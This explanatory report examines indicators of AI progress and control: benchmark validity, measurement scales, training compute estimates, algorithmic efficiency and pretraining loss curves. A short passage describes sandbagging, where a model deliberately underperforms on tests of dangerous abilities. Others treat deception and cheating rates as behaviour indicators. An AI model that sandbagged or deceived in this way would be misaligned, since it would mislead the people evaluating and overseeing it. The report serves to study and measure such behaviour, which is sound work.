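# Quantitative indicators for tracking AI progress, alignment and human control

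## What these indicators measure and when a measurement is valid

People rely largely on numbers to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing and whether it stays under human control. These numbers, called indicators, include the computation used to train a model, its score on a test, the share of some job it now does, and the rate at which it disobeys instructions. Analysts follow an indicator over time because they think it reflects something they cannot observe directly, called its construct, such as general capability or human control. An indicator may be precise to several decimal places and still be a poor guide to its construct. It may also rank two models correctly without showing how much better one is.

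### Models, benchmarks and agents

Most of the indicators concern large language models, which developers build in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that needs the most data and computation. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to reduce its errors. Developers then refine the model in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for answers that people prefer or that a program has checked to be correct, such as a sum or a piece of code. A growing part of recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and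 an indicator measured at the end of pretraining does not capture either.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory, so that it can work through a task in many steps with little supervision. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a famous benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics and international law. Random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and its GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023.

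### Five kinds of indicator

| Kind | What someone counts | Examples | Usual construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Resources that go into a model | Training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps | Potential for capability |
| Performance | Results on set tasks | Pretraining loss (the error in predicting text), benchmark scores, length of tasks completed | General capability |
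| Outcomes | Work done outside the test | Share of jobs or of computer code that AI handles | Economic or scientific effect |
| Behaviour | How often a model acts in some unwanted way | Rates of deception or cheating | Alignment |
| Oversight | What people check, and what they could stop | Share of an agent's actions that someone reviews | Human control |

Inputs are the easiest to count but the least directly connected to anything people care about for its own sake. Behaviour and oversight are much more closely connected, but companies hold most of the data, and Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about systems that developers use only internally.

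A good reading in one row does not imply a good reading in another. More training compute has usually brought better performance, but better performance leads less reliably to better outcomes. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and results in practice the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Some publishers merge several indicators into one composite score, which has the problems of each indicator and also depends on how the publisher weights them.

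### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Performance indicators measure capabilities, and behaviour indicators measure propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, providers must examine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

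The two call for different mathematics. More capability never hurts, so the probability of success on a task rises steadily with it. In the standard model from educational testing,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the steepness of the rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With a propensity, too much and too little can both do harm. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who use this example, therefore multiply two S-curves, one rising and one falling:

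$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between b_l and b_u. The factor A scales the peak up to 1. If the upper limit b_u goes to infinity, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Simple misbehaviour rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the task as well as the system. Suppose a system slightly prefers red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the preference is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it will choose correctly. The same system's failure rate over a set of such choices therefore depends on how many close calls the set contains. Likewise, a report that a model deceives in 3% of cases is hard to interpret without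 knowing which cases were tested.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one end or the other of four propensities, including risk aversion. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. Because the researchers induced these tendencies, the results are stronger evidence that the method can detect a shift than that it can measure the tendencies a model has by default.

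*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that solves a problem without having seen the answer must have been able to solve it, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been poorly prompted, or may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than a high score is that the model has it.

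### Reliability and construct validity

Every AI indicator involves two inferences, one from the score to the ability that the test samples and another from that ability to whatever people wanted to know. Suppose a hotel in Lyon hires a woman for its front desk because she scored 80% in a written French exam. The manager first infers from her score that she knows written French well, which fails if the exam questions happened to suit her. The manager then infers that she can handle an angry guest in French, which can fail even if the score measured her written French accurately.

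Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. METR, a research group, estimates the longest programming tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that one more or one fewer task in the test might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The MMLU benchmark became unreliable for a different reason, known as saturation. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be due to chance.

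Judgement also adds noise. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items for 28 propensities, each item written for a particular band on a seven-point scale. A newer model then rated the items without seeing the intended band. Its rating matched the intended band exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items, and was within one level at both ends of the band on 83.2%.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects its construct and not something else. A test can be reliable without being valid in this sense. For example, if the questions in a reasoning benchmark have leaked into a model's training data, the model may answer them from memory. It would then score high every time, but those scores would be weak evidence that it can reason. Repeating the test does not reveal this problem. Finding it requires an argument, preferably supported by evidence, for why the questions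 should measure reasoning.

### How well benchmark authors support their claims

*Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), is the largest check on whether benchmark authors supply such arguments. It began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

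In their review, Bean and colleagues split each benchmark into four parts: the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claim its creators made. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they doubt that its score measures logical reasoning in general. They also report that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

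Across the 445, nearly every article was weak in at least one of the four parts:

- 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering terms such as "harmlessness" on which there is no agreement.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their items from whatever data lay to hand, and a further 27.0% took some of them that way.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
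- 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

Using convenient data can make a benchmark less valid. The AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a source for benchmarks, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it does not predict how well a model will handle large, awkward numbers, which language models struggle with. Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark authors define the phenomenon before choosing tasks, measure side skills such as formatting separately, hold back some items to detect leaks, analyse the errors models make, and explicitly argue for the benchmark's validity.

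The review graded what papers reported, so a benchmark might be good even if its paper never discussed validity. Most articles had a single main reviewer, and where two people coded the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out tests that companies release without going through a conference, and several of the most quoted indicators of AI progress come from outside conferences.

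*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks with saturated or unreliable results. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less (discriminant validity). Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check because pairs with the same label, such as bias or refusal, produced unrelated rankings. Capability benchmarks failed the discriminant check because "reasoning" tests agreed with "knowledge" tests about as well as tests within each category agreed with one another. In a subset where the researchers could separate the effects, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

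BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

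Correlations cannot fully settle what these benchmarks measure. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that "bias" may cover several separate things, in which case even valid tests would be expected to agree only weakly. They also acknowledge that a single general ability may explain why all the capability scores correlate. Still, a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures, and weaker for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks.

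### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even a valid score supports only some statements. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by the comparisons they allow. Temperature illustrates the three types of scale that matter for AI.

"Cold, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale. It gives only an order, so we can say that today is hotter than yesterday but not by how much. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which a step of one unit means the same amount everywhere. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, so we can ask whether warming has sped up. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, such as the kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero. On that scale the same two temperatures are 283 and 293, a difference of about 3.5%.

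Ranking models requires an ordinal scale. Claiming that progress is steady, slowing or accelerating requires an interval scale, and claiming that one model is "ten times as capable" as another requires a ratio scale. FLOP counts form a ratio scale because zero means no operations and every operation counts the same. Benchmark scores do not show how many times more one model understands than another. GPT-4 answered almost twice as many MMLU questions correctly as GPT-3, but the ratio rises to more than three when the 25 points that guessing earns are subtracted from both scores.

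Rates of change can also mislead, because scores level off when a test runs out of usable questions, and this can look like slowing progress. It happened with MMLU, where OpenAI's scores went from 86.4% with GPT-4 to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is close to impossible without cheating. Harder tests and better statistical methods can remove the ceiling, but critics doubt that any present measure of AI capability reaches even the interval level.

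### Logarithmic axes

Many charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis each centimetre adds the same amount. On a logarithmic one each centimetre multiplies by the same factor, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lie at equal distances. A quantity y that starts at y₀ and doubles every T months follows y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), where t is the time in months. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

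$$\log_{10} y = \log_{10} y_0 + \frac{\log_{10} 2}{T}\,t$$

which is a straight line in t. A straight line on such a chart therefore means exponential growth, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. A line that bends upwards means growth faster than exponential.

METR's task lengths show why people use logarithmic axes. Lee lists lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours for later models, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear axis ending at 12 hours, the first three would all lie in the bottom 6% of the chart. A logarithmic axis spreads them out and shows that each model's task length was between 4 and 10 times that of the one before.

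The same compression makes uncertainty look smaller. The interval from 5 to 66 hours fills about 60% of a linear axis from zero to 100 hours. On a logarithmic axis from one second to 100 hours, it fills only a fifth and looks like a modest error bar, although its upper end is 13 times its lower end. A logarithmic axis also requires a ratio scale, because ratios are meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. Hours of human work meet this requirement, so a straight line on METR's chart shows that task length grows exponentially, but how fast ability grows depends on how ability relates to hours.

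## Training compute on a logarithmic scale

Training compute is one of the few AI indicators with a record going back decades. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models, the oldest from the 1950s. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts the best-known models and explains Epoch's counting rules.

### How analysts count operations

For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate: the parameters N, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the tokens of training text D. The total is roughly

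$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies once by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones in a long text. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

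For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reading in log10 FLOP is the base-10 logarithm of this number, 25.56.

Developers often keep N and D secret. Epoch then estimates compute from the hardware, if it knows the chips and the training time. Suppose a developer discloses that it ran 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit number format, so the chips could have done 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed. In practice they do fewer, because they spend some of the time waiting for data. At 40% of peak speed the total is 4.7 × 10²⁵, and at 30% it is 3.5 × 10²⁵. Because this method relies on a guess about utilisation, Epoch prefers to count operations directly where it can.

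When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch sometimes infers training compute from the cost of training or from the model's benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used as evidence of how compute relates to those scores, because Epoch has to assume that relationship to make them.

Epoch's 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of 3 either way for estimates based on solid technical details, 10 for those based on something like a detailed leak, and 31 for best guesses. In December 2026 the highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 26.97 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, as Our World in Data points out, and many of those are the newest leading models.

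### What one unit means

One unit of log10 FLOP is a tenfold increase in compute, and a doubling is 0.30 units. Anywhere on the scale, a twofold error in estimated compute shifts the reading by as much as a real doubling. For example, if the model above had been trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its reading would have been 25.86. An analyst who wrongly believed it had been trained on 30 trillion would get the same reading.

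According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or 0.63 units a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Epoch's narrowest confidence interval, a factor of 3 either way, is almost one unit wide, which equals a year and a half of growth at that pace. The widest equals nearly five years. Errors of this size don't obscure the long trend, which spans about ten units, but they may invalidate a comparison of two rival models released in the same year.

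Those ten units, a ten-billion-fold increase, are the main reason for using logarithms. The other reason is that models improve smoothly on this scale. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the finding that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in compute. In its simplest form, with L for the error and a and α for constants,

$$L = aC^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_{10} L = \log_{10} a - \alpha \log_{10} C$$

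so every extra unit of log10 FLOP divides the error by the same factor.

Equal steps on this scale add unequal amounts of compute. Going from 25 to 26 takes 9 × 10²⁵ additional operations, and going from 26 to 27 takes 9 × 10²⁶, so at a fixed price per operation, each step costs ten times as much as the one before. A value of 26 represents ten times as much compute as 25, although the number is only 4% higher. Percentage differences between values aren't meaningful because zero on this scale represents one operation, not the absence of compute.

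A unit on this scale also does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) merged 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each built with the same methods at different sizes. Their fitted slopes imply that ten times the compute added about 0.46 points within the LLaMA 2 family but only 0.28 within LLaMA 3.1, a difference they could not explain.

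### What the count leaves out

The formula 6ND covers pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model also uses compute to generate large numbers of attempted answers before any parameter changes. Epoch's definition of training compute includes fine-tuning after pretraining. But Anson Ho, lead author of the benchmark study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that developers publish too little about post-training for outsiders to work out a reliable trend.

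Training compute excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. This has become a large omission. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Numerical precision creates a different problem. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, although the 8-bit operation is faster and less precise. On older Nvidia chips, 8-bit arithmetic runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. On the newer Rubin chips it runs 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips could therefore add 0.64 units to its reading with the same chips in the same time.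 The count would not reflect that the extra operations are probably less useful than the earlier ones.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can lower a model's compute reading without a similar loss of capability. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute. Its reading is 1.5 units lower because the compute used to train the teacher is counted in the teacher's entry. The count also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Failed runs and small trials before the final training run are left out too, although developers need them to learn how to make the final run efficient.

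### Effective compute

If a developer finds a better method, it can reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers put this on the compute scale by asking how much compute the old method would have needed for the same result, and they call the answer effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}$$

The logarithms of computation and algorithmic efficiency add up to the logarithm of effective compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from its records that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Effective compute rose tenfold, which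 is one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, with 0.48 of that unit coming from more computation and 0.52 from better methods.

Companies can do this because they know how their own methods scale, but outsiders have to infer it from released models. One approach is to pick a level of capability, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute at each date, and measure how fast that compute falls. With only a handful of models per level, this approach has produced estimates as absurd as a 30,000-fold drop per year.

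Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation for the capability score of each model m, with F for its training FLOP:

$$\text{capability}_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

Here k is the amount of capability that compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from the three LLaMA families, since models within a family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. Given k, every other model's score and FLOP count yield its b. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

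$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

or 0.77 units of log10 FLOP. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year in total, so on this estimate better methods supplied slightly more than half of the progress and additional compute supplied the rest.

The range runs from 1, which would mean no gain in efficiency, to 50. Most of that spread comes from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in k have a large effect on the result. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. All three families come from one company and contain four models each. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

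The equation has problems that more data on k would not solve. It assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, so that a method equivalent to doubling compute at 10²¹ FLOP has the same effect at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. They excluded distilled models because their recorded compute is misleading. The term b is also a remainder that includes anything that raises a model's score without raising its recorded FLOP, such as better algorithms, cleaner data or uncounted reinforcement learning.

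### Why the estimates of efficiency disagree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three older estimates that all fall between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. Newer estimates vary more widely. In his February essay, Ho found published figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold, and he warned that his guess might change from day to day.

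*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed.

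| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | log10 units per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 0.20 |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, in small models | about 1.9× | 0.27 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, scored on many benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) | 0.77 (0–1.7) |
| Ho's own best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | 1.0 (0.3–1.7) |
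| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of data separately from that of models and training methods. They trained small models using combinations of the public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Estimates that hold data fixed, such as Gundlach's, omit the gain from data, which was the larger of the two.

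Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and Patel and Han doubt that the split holds at the larger scale. Small models have limited capacity and gain a lot from carefully selected text. They also think better architectures were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot measure.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models to measure the effect of each. Even after adding others from the literature, they could explain less than a factor of 100. They found that much of the rest depended on scale. In one of their comparisons, which Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind current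 language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Today's training runs are many orders of magnitude larger, so the size of the gain there is uncertain. But if the gain grows with compute at all, a model has no single effective compute, because the figure depends on the scale used for the comparison.

Davidson argues that this matters less for the figures companies use internally. In his example, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods using only the 10²⁵ FLOP of the 2025 model. The gain might then be 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models. His argument relies on a guess that companies compare methods every few months, and he asks them to publish the data.

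### Leading models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Outsiders rarely get facts to check such estimates against, but on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that some had used considerably less, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. The statement drew attention partly because laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold.

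McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and said only "most", so there may be exceptions. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Even so, models near the frontier were below 26.0 in a year when Epoch estimated GPT-6 Astra at 26.97.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed the same point that day in his essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability, and that pretraining loss was a much better guide to a model's capability than total training compute. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. His view gives algorithms a larger role than Ho and colleagues' central estimate does, but their range is wide enough to include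 it.

The same reading represents more effective compute each year as training methods improve. If methods improve 6-fold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2024 methods, so a reading of 26.0 becomes 27.6 in effective terms. With Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, the effective reading could be anywhere from 26.6 to 29.4. Comparisons across years need this correction, but nobody outside the companies can make it with any precision.

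Matching a given model's capability still takes some minimum amount of compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that newer methods have since tripled efficiency. If so, another developer using those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. A very large training run is therefore still fairly good evidence of a capable model, at least when the developer is competent. A small run is only weak evidence that a model lacks capability, and that evidence becomes weaker each year as methods improve.

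Anthropic needs a lot of compute even though its final training runs are small. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, an annual increase of 0.60 on a base-10 logarithmic scale of dollars.

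### Growth in chip capacity

Chips are harder to hide than training runs, so analysts also track the computing power of the whole industry. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Its *AI chip sales* gives the example of a million Google TPUv7 chips, which count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

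Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.40 log10 units, which is slower than during a surge in 2023. The total computing power of all AI chips has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 0.52 units, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The two figures are compatible because the longer period includes the surge. Over the latest year, the total grew 2.6-fold, or 0.41 units, close to the growth in sales.

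Both rates are lower than that of notable models' training compute, which has grown by 0.63 units a year since 2010. The compute used in single training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips or running for longer.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what chips can do. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of agent work the world's chips could support grew by 0.66 units in the same year that 8-bit capacity grew by 0.41. Total capacity also does not show who uses the chips. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, so capacity could double without any leading developer having more to train with. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed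 tracking how each company divides its compute among different uses, which is a more direct indicator.

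## Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Better data and better algorithms reduce it, as does more compute, which is why Kaplan considers it a better guide to capability than compute. Developers treated their loss figures as trade secrets until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve covering roughly four years of models.

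### How to compute loss

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester notes the probability pᵢ that it gave to the token that really did come next. Over N tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 100%, and adds more the lower that probability was. Suppose the model gave four correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 0.83. The token with a probability of 10% accounts for more than two-thirds of the total.

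Two conversions make a loss easier to interpret:

$$\text{typical probability} = e^{-L} \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. In the example it is 44%, lower than the ordinary average of 57.5%, because a single low probability reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. The perplexity is 2.3, so the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

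OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 to 0.761, the value for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. If the figures use natural logarithms, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) assumes, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%, and perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. If they use base-2 logarithms, the probability rose from 50% to 59%.

### Prediction as compression

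A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well. Compression programs give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the ideal code for a token of probability p is −log₂ p bits long. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.69) therefore gives the number of bits per token that a file would need if it were compressed using the model's predictions. A million tokens of code would take up about 163 kilobytes at GPT-4o's loss of 0.904, and about 137 kilobytes at GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761.

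In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his case for the measure on this equivalence. He sees modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then harnessing the intelligence that results.

Compression might require intelligence. For example, programmers write tests that state what a function should return, such as 119 for a price of 100 with 19% tax. To give "119" a high probability, a model has to work out what the function does. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are much easier to predict. If one token in a hundred needs real reasoning, and a new model raises its probability from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.022. A small fall in loss can therefore come from either a large gain in ability or slightly better predictions of easy tokens.

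### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase held out of training. Pachocki wrote that publishing the values "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He also wants developers to use loss when they set common limits on their models.

机器之心 summarises his reasons for preferring loss. Loss expresses broad capability in one number and saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a large fall may warn them of new abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

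Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, a developer that expects its next model to reach a loss of 0.70 can expect it to be stronger but doesn't know what it will be able to do.

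The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

The test data also limits what the curve can show, because the curve measures how well models predict one company's code, while people care about general capability. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to put in the training data. A developer that added more code would probably lower its loss on this test even if the model became no better at law or history.

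### The acceleration in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its loss values, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model, which has a loss of 0.732.

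The steeper line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. 机器之心 reports that METR puts it at roughly 4 to 10 times the earlier pace. It also reports that METR found no acceleration of that size in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore poor evidence that capability accelerated sevenfold.

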